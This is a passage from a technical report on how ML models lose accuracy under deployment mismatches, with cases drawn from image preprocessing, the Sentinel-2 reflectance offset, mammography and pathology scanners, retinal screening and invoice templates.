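| Resize method, average | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| Resize method, worst | 1.69 | 3.15 | 0.04 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 8-bit integers | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Pooling | 1.24 | 3.14 | 4.02 |
| Upsampling | not tested | 1.66 | 3.06 |
| Box calculation | not applicable | 2.39 | not applicable |
| All combined | 3.95 | 10.67 | 4.51 |

The detector's 10.67-point loss is the largest in the detection tests and more than a quarter of its original score. The largest loss among classifiers is 9.97 points, for MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers that started at 63.4%. The worst resize method alone accounts for 9.31 points. The 10.67- and 9.97-point losses both come from combining all the mismatches, so a product that differs from the training setup in only one step should usually lose less.

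Larger models in the same family tended to lose less. When the decoder changed, the smallest ResNet lost an average of 1.98 points and ResNet-101 only 0.68. Swin Transformers lost less than 0.2 points on average from a new decoder but about one point from the colour conversion, whereas no convolutional network lost more than 0.26 points from the colour conversion. Switching to 16-bit numbers made almost no difference to any classifier. In some cases the loss depended on the combination of changes. ResNet-50 lost just 0.06 points from 8-bit integers alone, but 1.09 points when they were added to other mismatches.

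These figures probably understate how many answers changed, because new errors can offset corrected ones, as they did when Cidon and colleagues varied only the file format. On the other hand, *SysNoise* used mismatches created for the study and left tests on deployed systems for later. It also tested no vision-language models. Its language models processed only text, and lower numerical precision reduced their scores by less than half a point, which is little evidence of how a wrong resize would affect a model reading small print in a photograph.

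### Training on the right variations

General-purpose robustness methods helped little. *SysNoise* tested ResNet-50 with several kinds of data augmentation, which alters training images so that a model learns to cope with variety. This reduced the losses from decoders and pooling but increased those from resizing and lower precision. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images, increased the losses for 80% of the mismatch types.

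Adapting the model during use often seriously hurt performance. TENT adjusts a network to make its answers on incoming images more confident. With TENT, ResNet-50's average loss from a new decoder rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points. The researchers suggest that the pixel differences were so small that the adjustment did more damage than the mismatch.

Choosing the decoder or resize method at random during training was simpler and worked better. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear method scored 76.6% with that method, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. After mixed training, it scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods tested. Mixed training reduces accuracy very little, but developers have to know which variations to include.

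### A satellite archive that moved by 1,000

A software update can change the pixel values stored in an image file. Free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission, are used to make many maps of crops, forests and floods. The mission's surface images store reflectance, the share of incoming light that the ground reflects, as a whole number. Until January 2022, users could divide that number by 10,000 to get the reflectance. The European Space Agency (ESA) then introduced a new version of its processing software, baseline 04.00, which adds 1,000 to the stored values.

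ESA's *Level 2A Algorithms and Products* dates the change to 25 January 2022 and lists the correction as an initial offset of −1,000 for all bands (the separate ranges of wavelength that the satellite measures). Zero still means "no data". The purpose was to preserve information about very dark surfaces, where noise and atmospheric correction can push the calculated reflectance below zero. As Jan, in *Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products*, a post by a Sentinel-2 technical manager on ESA's forum, explains, earlier versions had forced such values into the permitted range. If $D$ is the stored value, the new conversion is

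$$\text{reflectance} = \frac{D - 1000}{10{,}000}$$

A user replying to Jan noticed that ESA's specification printed the formula without the brackets, so only the offset would be divided by 10,000. A program that followed this version would subtract 0.1 from the stored value instead of 1,000.

The effect is easy to see in the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI), a common measure of plant cover. Healthy leaves absorb red light, $R$, and reflect near-infrared light, $N$, so the index compares the two:

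$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{N-R}{N+R}$$

A green field with old-style values of 500 in red and 3,000 in near-infrared has an index of $2500/3500 \approx 0.71$. Under the new baseline the file contains 1,500 and 4,000. If the user leaves the offset in, the index falls to $2500/5500 \approx 0.45$, although nothing in the field has changed. The offset cancels out in the numerator but adds 2,000 to the denominator:

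$$\text{NDVI}_{\text{wrong}} = \text{NDVI} \times \frac{N+R}{N+R+2000}$$

| Example surface | Red | Near-infrared | Correct index | Offset left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green field | 500 | 3,000 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Sparse plants, bright soil | 1,400 | 2,600 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sparse plants, dark soil | 700 | 1,300 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The two sparse surfaces should have the same index, but leaving the offset in gives them different values. Lowering a threshold therefore can't repair the error, and a user has to subtract the offset before calculating the index. In the thread under Jan's post, one person reported that a bare-ground threshold based on fieldwork no longer fitted the new images.

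ESA had announced the change well in advance. The French research laboratory CESBIO described the new coding in *Turbulences ahead for Sentinel-2 users* (2021), when the change was planned for 26 October. ESA moved the date to 15 November, then postponed it again in *Copernicus Sentinel-2 processing baseline update postponed to January 2022* to give users more time to adapt their software. Copernicus Australasia's *Sentinel-2 product upgrade* warned of "a high risk" to processing systems and their products.

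Some users were still surprised. On ESA's forum, De Sancts reported that his vegetation index had been about 0.1 lower than the one from Landsat, an American satellite programme, since the end of January. The table shows an error of that size for bright soil. Alessandro, who replied, suspected the offset and pointed to an earlier thread, *Sentinel-2 MSI Level-1c Band 10 values*, about unusually high readings in the band used to map thin cloud.

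Déprez describes a more dramatic failure in *Shift of 1000 in S2 reflectance since 25-01-22*. Sen2Cor, the software that corrects Sentinel-2 images for the atmosphere and classifies their pixels, was labelling everything as cloud. Newer versions of Sen2Cor handle the offset automatically, but Déprez had set up the system to try an older version whenever a newer one failed. The older version did not account for the offset, so the system kept running but produced useless results.

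### What happened to trained models

These forum reports involve formulas and processing software, and evidence about neural networks is thinner. Muhawenayo, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *PRUE*, tested models that draw the boundaries of farm fields from Sentinel-2 images. They propose measuring how far a model's score moves when the same images go through different preparation, such as leaving out the offset or dividing by 3,000 instead of 10,000. If $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the score with the training preparation and $m_j$ the score with the $j$-th of $J$ alternatives, the sensitivity is

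$$\Delta_{\text{prep}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left|m_{\text{ref}} - m_j\right|$$

In their brightness tests, an existing model's pixel overlap score of 0.68 changed by 0.05, and its score of 0.39 for finding whole fields changed by 0.04. The scores of the researchers' own model, which was trained with random changes in brightness and size, did not change to two decimal places. The tests did not isolate the missing offset, so its effect on either model could be larger or smaller. The results are consistent with the *SysNoise* finding that training on the kind of variation a model will encounter helps.

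The offset also affects the data used to train large models. TerraMesh is a collection of over 9 million samples, built to train a satellite model called TerraMind. Its creators reported removing the offset from images taken after the change. However, *Investigating a Hidden Data Inconsistency in TerraMesh* found that average values in every band were 722 to 966 lower in the later images than in the earlier ones. In the red band, the gap is about half a standard deviation. *EO-VAE* (2026) also describes two distinct populations of values in the collection.

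If someone had forgotten to subtract the offset, the later images would have higher values, not lower ones. Either somebody subtracted it twice from the later images, or the earlier images contained it too. The second explanation would hold if ESA had reprocessed the earlier images with the newer software, because they would then be in the new format despite their dates. In *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) advise map-makers to match their training data to the data sources and processing baselines available on the platform where they will produce the final map.

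The analysis of TerraMesh began when its author noticed odd fluctuations during training and poor results on another Sentinel-2 dataset. It suggests that TerraMind may also have been affected but does not test this. A network trained on both formats might learn to handle either one, or to treat the difference between them as a real feature of the landscape.

### Why nothing raises an error

A program usually stops when a file is damaged or an array has the wrong shape. After a change of decoder or resize method, however, the file still opens, and the array has the same height, width and number of channels, with values in the permitted range. The network can process any such array, so it returns an answer as usual.

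Looking at the images may not reveal the change either. A person can't see a difference of one or two grey levels, and many satellite image viewers adjust brightness and contrast automatically, which can hide a constant offset. ESA recorded the offset in a new metadata field, but older programs were not written to read it. Some platforms that redistribute Sentinel-2 images remove the offset first, so a user who subtracts it again creates a new error. Sialelli and colleagues recommend choosing a data provider at the start of a project, because switching providers between training and use can introduce a distribution shift.

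The usual accuracy test can miss the problem because developers often run it with the same libraries they used for training. Pitchai Muthu (2026) argues in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* that the system under test should include the whole path from sensor to model. One direct check is to run the same file through the training software and the deployed software and compare, number by number, the arrays each passes to the model.

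That check finds a changed decoder or resize method, but not a change by the data provider, because stored files keep their old values and both programs may misread a new file in the same way. To catch the Sentinel-2 offset, an operator would need to compare new images of a stable place with older ones, or with images from another satellite, as De Sancts did.

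## What has a change of equipment done to medical imaging AI?

The NHS breast-screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, uses five X-ray machines of the same make and model, Hologic's Selenia Dimensions. Two people read each woman's images, and if they disagree, a third decides. A study of 55,916 women who attended between April 2016 and March 2019 found that the service had recalled 5.0% of them for further tests. The researchers ran the stored images through Mia, Kheiron's commercial AI system, to see what it would have recommended. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron had set the decision threshold in advance at 0.1117.

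At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the 45,444 women in the test set. Yet its scores separated women with and without cancer well, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

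Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers, including Hologic, but had never evaluated it on this model of machine. The researchers sent the company a separate set of images from the site, which it used to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. This exposed a second problem, a sudden and lasting jump in the share of women Mia flagged on four of the machines. The jumps began on different dates, and metadata in the image files showed that each date matched an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

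Mia flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month under the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% under the new software, roughly three times as many. Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's monthly recall rate stayed below 10% throughout, and their sensitivity and specificity both rose slightly, so the upgrade does not seem to have made the images worse for people.

The different dates are strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. The upgrade included several changes that might affect the images, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

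Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new.

| 45,444 women, 303 cancers found by screening | Mia, preset threshold | Mia, threshold per software version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Cancers caught | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |
| Share of recalls with cancer | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

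The new thresholds would have spared 16,033 women a recall but missed 21 more cancers, about 760 fewer recalls for each extra cancer missed. Even 13.0% is above the British limit of 9%, although that limit applies to a whole reading team's decision, not a single reader's.

With the new thresholds, Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, cancers that doctors find between screening visits. Some of those flags may have been luck. Mia flagged 15 of the 56 women whose earlier images showed no visible lesion even in hindsight, and a recall rate of 13% would produce about seven such flags on its own.

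This was a retrospective study of one product at one centre, and no woman was recalled because of Mia. It shows how large the effect of an upgrade can be, but not how often such effects occur.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

A small calculation shows how recalls can triple while the ranking of patients stays the same. Its figures are illustrative and do not come from the Scottish data.

Suppose the scores of healthy women follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and 5% of them exceed the threshold. The threshold is then 1.645 standard deviations above the average healthy score. If an upgrade raises every score by 0.6 standard deviations, the gap shrinks to 1.045, and the share of healthy women above the threshold becomes

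$$P(Z > 1.645 - 0.6) = P(Z > 1.045) \approx 0.15$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A modest rise has a large effect because the threshold is in the tail of the curve, and many healthy women score just below it.

Now suppose that 80 in 10,000 women have cancer, and that their scores have the same spread as those of healthy women but average three standard deviations higher.

| Change in every score | Healthy women flagged | Cancers caught | Cancers missed | AUC |
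|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 496 | 73 | 7 | 0.98 |
| Up by 0.6 | 1,468 | 78 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Down by 0.6 | 123 | 62 | 18 | 0.98 |

The downward change is more dangerous and harder to notice. A clinic will soon see that it is recalling three times as many women, but a drop in recalls looks like an improvement. The extra missed cancers may not be found until months or years later, when the women develop symptoms or return for their next screening.

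### When a new threshold is enough

In this example, raising or lowering the threshold by 0.6 restores the original decisions exactly. More generally, suppose new equipment turns each score $s$ into $g(s)$, where $g$ always gives a higher result for a higher score. The patients stay in the same order, so a threshold of $g(t)$ flags the same people that $t$ did before. Real equipment rarely changes scores this neatly, since two women with equal scores on the old machine may get different scores on the new one. But if the AUC stays about the same, a new threshold can usually recover most of the performance.

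Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested a way to do this without knowing who has cancer. Their method gives each score from a new machine the value that held the same rank on the old one. A score higher than 95% of those from the new machine, for example, becomes the score that was higher than 95% of those from the old machine. If $F_{\text{new}}$ and $F_{\text{old}}$ give the share of scores at or below a value, the corrected score is

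$$s' = F_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(s)\big)$$

The researchers trained a network on British mammograms and set its threshold on images from Hologic machines so that sensitivity equalled specificity. They then tested it on images from three other manufacturers' machines. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a test no better than chance scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

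| Machine | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto (Hungary) | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens (UK) | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE (UK) | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The correction more than doubled the index on the Giotto machine. On the other two machines, it restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but the index barely changed because one rose about as much as the other fell. The Giotto images also came from another country, so the machine may not be the only reason for the original drop.

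In a simulation, the researchers sharpened the Hologic images to imitate a software update. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly, so an upgrade like the one in Scotland could plausibly have the same effect. Images of as few as 250 women from a new machine were enough for a good correction. Kheiron, the maker of Mia, was among the institutions behind the work.

The method assumes no label shift. If cancer is more common among the new patients, their scores should be higher, and forcing the scores back to the old distribution would hide some of those cancers. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that a person can investigate.

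The recall rate of Google's mammography system varied by machine. In the retrospective part of *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, but only 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model. In the later live trial, it read new mammograms at two London screening services without affecting anyone's care. Its recall rates were initially 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers, and the trial led to a new threshold.

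After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Their target was at most two percentage points above the first reader's rate, which was now 4.7% at both services, so only one service met it. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier retrospective study. The original thresholds came from images that were seven or eight years old, and the machines, the women attending and the readers' habits had all changed since then, so the machines were probably only part of the cause.

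### When the ranking itself is damaged

Suppose new equipment blurs small details, so that cancers look more like healthy tissue. In the earlier example, the average cancer score might fall from three standard deviations above the healthy average to two, while healthy scores stay the same. The AUC drops from 0.98 to 0.92. The old threshold still flags 5% of healthy women, but it now catches only 64% of cancers instead of 91%. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 91% again would also flag 26% of healthy women. No threshold restores both figures, because the scores no longer separate the two groups as well.

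Differences between mammography machines may have affected an AI system's scores in a Swiss screening programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from three kinds of machine. The system scores each case from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE ones and 3 on the Philips ones. For cancers that the programme had detected, the median was 75 on Siemens, 74 on GE and 28 on Philips.

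The researchers chose the threshold with the highest Youden's index, first for all three machines together, where the threshold was 23, and then for each machine separately. Sensitivity in the table includes cancers that doctors found within a year of a normal screening result.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged, shared threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity, shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
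| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Sensitivity of human double reading | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% overall, and the system caught two more of the cancers that the programme had detected. But it still missed 8 of 33 such cancers on the Philips machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI system on some machines.

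The evidence that the ranking is worse on Philips machines is only suggestive. That group had just 35 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of 77.1% runs from 59.9% to 89.6%. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6%, not far below the 87.7% on Siemens machines. A different threshold might have caught more cancers while raising more false alarms. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new patients.

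The researchers suspect that the system was trained on too few images from this kind of machine. An executive at iCAD, which makes the system, told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. Image quality or the machine's image processing could also be responsible.

Separate thresholds can mislead radiologists who see the scores. In this programme, a score of 20 would count as suspicious on a Philips machine but not on a Siemens one. A radiologist who reads images from both could easily dismiss a finding on a Philips image because its score looks low.

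### Screening programmes where performance held up

The Scottish results became known because something had gone visibly wrong, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. In the Google study, performance was essentially consistent across Hologic, GE and Siemens machines, except on the newer Hologic model.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports better results in Grampian from a newer version of Mia, used there in 2023. Routine screening found cancer in 106 of 10,889 women. Mia also flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had not recalled. After reviewing their images again, doctors called back 55 of them and found 11 more cancers, an increase of 10.4%.

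This is good evidence that the system was useful on that equipment, but it provides little evidence of how it performs when the equipment changes, because the service paused all changes to its X-ray machines during the study. Kheiron had recommended a fresh calibration beforehand, but time and governance constraints prevented it, so the researchers used thresholds from the earlier data. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The researchers suggest that ordinary variation or a software change before the study began may explain the difference.

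The largest reassuring result comes from Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. They chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. They also made the final decisions and may have corrected some of the AI's mistakes. The study shows that AI-supported screening can work well across many sites, but it doesn't measure how much the system's scores varied between machines.

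Differences in how an image was taken also affect human readers. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* describes a study of 28,278 mammograms in which higher X-ray exposure was associated with lower specificity for an AI model but not for radiologists. The radiologists, but not the AI, had slightly lower specificity when the breast was compressed more strongly. A second reader with different weaknesses can be valuable, but the difference also means that a clinic can't rely on its radiologists' results to reveal a problem with the AI.

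### Stained tissue and slide scanners

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of tissue on glass slides. A laboratory stains the tissue with dyes and a scanner digitizes the slide, so the image's appearance depends on both the staining and the scanner. In sample images from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue from one Dutch hospital is markedly more purple than the same type of tissue from another. *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading* compared images of the same slides from several scanners and found remarkable variation. One scanner had a faulty part that left its images out of focus, a problem that changing a model's decision threshold cannot fix.

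For years, the standard test of this problem was Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals. Researchers train a model to recognise cancer in small image patches from three of the hospitals, then test it on the other two. When Roschewitz and colleagues did this in 2023 with ResNet-50, an older type of network, the AUC held steady but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed. Youden's index was 0.868 and 0.859 at the two new hospitals, and 0.864 and 0.863 after correction. The change of laboratory had mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, as had happened with the Siemens and GE machines in Britain.

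Many newer systems start from a pathology foundation model, a large encoder trained on many tissue images. Developers then train a smaller classifier on its output for a particular task. One might hope that training on such varied images would teach the encoder to ignore differences between laboratories.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. The centre was easier to predict from their output than the cancer type was. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises these results, a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the models. Virchow2 was the only model whose output reflected biological features more strongly than the centre, and the difference was slight.

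This resembles the camera traces that Ramos and colleagues found in general-purpose encoders. Information about the centre does harm only if the classifier uses it. Suppose one hospital supplied most of the training images of one cancer type, and a second hospital most of another. The classifier can then do well in training partly by recognising the hospital. When the first hospital sends in a case of the second type, its familiar colours bias the classifier towards the first type. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* found systematic errors of this kind and traced them to images of other classes from the same centre.

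*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues later tested a larger set of 20 models and found none fully robust. Standardising the images' colours and correcting the models' output for differences between centres did not eliminate the drops in performance. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, also found that foundation models' results depended on the scanner.

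Evidence is mixed on whether larger training sets make models more robust. Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides on different scanners, in which neither model size nor the scale of training reliably predicted robustness. Both findings can be true, because centres differ in staining and patients as well as scanners, and more data may help with some of these differences more than others.

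In the same-slide study, the AUC stayed largely stable, but calibration, the match between a model's scores and the actual probability of disease, varied with the scanner. The results for mammograms were similar. A test that reports only the AUC would miss this variation in calibration. These studies are benchmarks and do not show how many patients have been misdiagnosed because of a change of scanner or stain.

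### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Conditions in a clinic can also stop a model from giving any answer. Google developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness, and tried it in clinics in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used it.

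In the first six months, the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too dark or blurred to grade. Good photographs need a dark room, because pupils widen in the dark and the camera can capture more of the retina, but many clinics had no room they could darken properly. The nurses were sometimes frustrated when the system rejected a photograph in which they could see the retina well enough.

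Refusing to grade a poor image is sensible because a guess could leave a patient's disease untreated. But patients without a result had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Accuracy measured only on gradable images does not reflect this burden.

A later prospective study in Thailand had much better results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and specificity was about 95% for both. The system could work in ordinary Thai clinics, although ungradable photographs were still one reason patients were sent to a specialist.

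## Why do document readers fail on templates they have not seen?

Companies use document readers to pull fields such as the date and the total from invoices, receipts and forms. Documents from one issuer usually share a template, a fixed layout in which only the details change. A reader that works well on the templates in its training data can fail when a supplier redesigns its invoice or a new supplier sends its first one. It may take the wrong number from a document that is sharp, well lit and easy for a person to read.

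### Words, positions and the page image

Many document readers start with optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds the words on a page and draws a box around each one. An invoice may contain a dozen amounts, and the words alone often don't show which amount belongs to which heading.

LayoutLM, a family of models that began in 2020, therefore adds the position of each word to the model's input. As El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding*, explain, the position consists of the coordinates of the word's box, $(x_0, y_0, x_1, y_1)$. In simplified form, the input for word $w_i$ is

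$$h_i = t(w_i) + u(x_0, y_0, x_1, y_1)$$

where $t$ turns the word into a list of numbers and $u$ does the same for its position. Later layers compare the words with one another, so the model can learn that an amount belongs to the heading on its left. It then gives each word a label, such as "date", "total" or "other". LayoutLMv3, from 2022, also takes in the page image, which shows ruled lines, logos and bold type.

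OCR errors carry over into the output of this kind of reader. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) kept the design of their document classifiers fixed and changed only the OCR engine, which shifted accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points. Many newer vision-language models skip OCR and generate the answer as text directly from the page image. They receive no separate list of coordinates, but they can still learn from the image where a field usually appears.

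### One invoice, before and after a redesign

Suppose a supplier's invoice shows a subtotal of €1,000, tax of €190 and, at the bottom right, a total of €1,190 next to the word "Total". Two clues identify the total: its heading and its position. A very simple reader could give each amount a score,

$$s = aH + bP$$

and pick the highest. $H$ is 1 if the heading means "total" and 0 otherwise, $P$ is 1 if the amount is at the bottom right and 0 otherwise, and the reader learns the weights $a$ and $b$ from examples.

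On the old invoices, the total scores $a+b$ and the other amounts score 0. A reader with $a=3$ and $b=1$ and one with $a=1$ and $b=3$ both find every total, so the training data can't show which is better.

The supplier then moves the total into a box at the top of the page, and the tax ends up at the bottom right.

| Weights | Total, old invoice | Total, new invoice | Tax, new invoice | Answer on new invoice |
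|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=3$, $b=1$ | 4 | 3 | 1 | €1,190 |
| $a=1$, $b=3$ | 4 | 1 | 3 | €190 |

The second reader has learned the usual position of the total rather than what makes an amount the total. Its confidence gives little sign of the mistake. If the standard softmax formula is used to convert its scores for the three amounts into probabilities, the reader is 96% confident in the right answer before the redesign and 84% confident in the wrong one afterwards. The wrong answer, €190, is also a valid amount, so a payment program may well accept it.

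Real models have millions of weights or more, but their training data can still leave it unclear whether the heading or the position identifies the total. Position may even be easier to learn, because suppliers use different headings ("Total", "Amount due", "Balance") but many put the figure in the same corner. *Information Extraction from Visually Rich Documents using LLM-based Organization of Documents* (Bhattacharyya, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) describes layout-aware models as effective at matching templates but weak on new formats. Reliance on a familiar layout can also lead software to flag genuine identity cards as forged.

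### How a random split hides the fault

Suppose a developer has 50 pages from each of 20 templates and randomly assigns 80% of the 1,000 pages to training and 20% to testing. Each test page will have, on average, about 39 pages from the same template in the training set, and the chance of having none is practically zero. The second reader would get a perfect score, because the total on each test page is in the same place as on the training pages from that template.

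Splitting the data by template keeps pages from the same template from appearing in both the training and test sets. The developer trains on all the pages from 16 templates and tests on all the pages from the other four. If the total appears in a different place on those four, the reader's test score falls, and the developer can find the problem before a customer does.

The test still has 200 pages, but they provide less evidence than 200 unrelated pages would. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that invoices from one supplier are not necessarily independent observations. If a reader makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is

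$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 200 independent pages, the limit is 1.5%. But if a reader tends to succeed or fail on a whole template at once, the developer effectively has only four trials, and the limit is 53%. Repeating the test with different templates held out, until each has been held out once, gives 20 trials and a limit of roughly 14%.

The random split does answer a narrower question, namely how well the reader copes with more pages from suppliers it already knows. If a share $q$ of incoming pages use new templates, overall accuracy is

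$$(1-q)A_{\text{known}} + qA_{\text{new}}$$

A document reader that is right on 98% of pages with known templates and 65% of pages with new ones will average about 95% when one page in ten has a new template. But it will be wrong on 35% of pages from a newly added supplier whose template it has not seen, so a company needs to know both the average and the accuracy on new templates.

### Twins in a standard benchmark

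RVL-CDIP, the usual benchmark for sorting documents by type, has many such twins. It contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés, all from the archives of lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that report results on it, and 23 of them tested document classification only on RVL-CDIP.

In their audit, the two researchers looked for test pages that had a copy in the training set or a template match there, such as the same order form filled in for another order. Software found the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared visual details and text. It flagged 35.2% of the test pages, including 82.2% of specifications and 68.8% of invoices but only 4.0% of handwritten pages. On pairs the researchers had judged by hand, every match it reported was genuine, but it missed about one in six,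 so the true rates are probably higher. The overlap was nearly the same in the validation set, which suggests that matching pages are spread throughout the collection and that a new random split would not remove them.

When Larson and Leach removed the flagged pages from the test, models trained on RVL-CDIP lost 1.8 to 4.2 points. They also tested ten general-purpose models that had never trained on the benchmark, to check whether the remaining pages were harder. Six of these models changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points, which supports leakage as the main explanation. The other four, language models that read the OCR text, changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points, so the remaining pages may be slightly harder for models that rely on text.

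Models can also rely on the identification codes that the parties stamped on about 92% of the pages during the lawsuits. The codes don't describe document type, but neighbouring codes tend to belong to similar documents, and nearly all the codes on handwritten pages start with a 5. A classifier that saw only the codes reached 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. When Larson and Leach erased the codes, the accuracy of Donut, a model that reads the page image without OCR, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Like the position of a total, the codes help only when new documents resemble the old ones.

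Leakage inflates scores on RVL-CDIP, but wrong labels lower them. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page and found errors in roughly 10.5% of the labels. Larson and Leach corrected or removed the faulty labels, erased the codes, excluded the flagged test pages and retrained the models. Scores were then 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original benchmark, with LayoutLMv3 reaching 96.5%.

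Even that score covers only pages from the same tobacco archive. RVL-CDIP-N, one of two tests on other sources, contains 1,002 documents that belong to the benchmark's categories but are mostly newer and often created on a computer rather than scanned. Models that use only the page image lost 16 to 28 points on them, whereas text models lost 3 to 4. A new source therefore lowered scores far more than removing twins did, at least for image-only models. Larson and Leach accepted only clear examples of each category, so messier documents could cause larger losses.

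RVL-CDIP-O, a test of out-of-distribution detection, contains 2,915 documents that fit none of the categories, including court filings and sheet music. Image-only models' ability to tell these from documents that do fit fell towards chance.

### Invoices, receipts and cheques from new templates

Classification uses the whole page, but extracting a field requires a model to find one particular value. The next experiments measure this with precision, the share of extracted values that are correct, and recall, the share of the values on the page that the model finds. They often combine the two as

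$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) compares large language models with an older method, a support vector machine, on synthetic Spanish electricity invoices that imitate the layouts of real companies. The support vector machine classifies each word from a window of eleven words around it. Its precision fell from 91.9% on templates it had trained on to 67.2% on a new one.

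That method received no page coordinates, so leaving out positions does not by itself solve the problem. When software converts a page to text, a new layout can put different words next to an amount, so the window of text around it no longer resembles the training examples.

Gómez and Sánchez gave the language models the text of three worked examples, each from a different template, then tested them on three other templates. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 95.2% precision on templates that looked structurally different from the examples and 96.2% with another choice of templates. Mistral-small, a smaller model, reached 91.5% and 92.6%, and often filled in fields that weren't on the invoice.

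LayoutLMv3 had more difficulty with receipts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that it reached an $F_1$ of 97.0% on CORD, a collection of Indonesian receipts. When they trained it only on the 100 receipts least similar to the test receipts, its $F_1$ fell to 78.8%. The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model given examples in its prompt, fell much less, from 95.7% to 92.1%.

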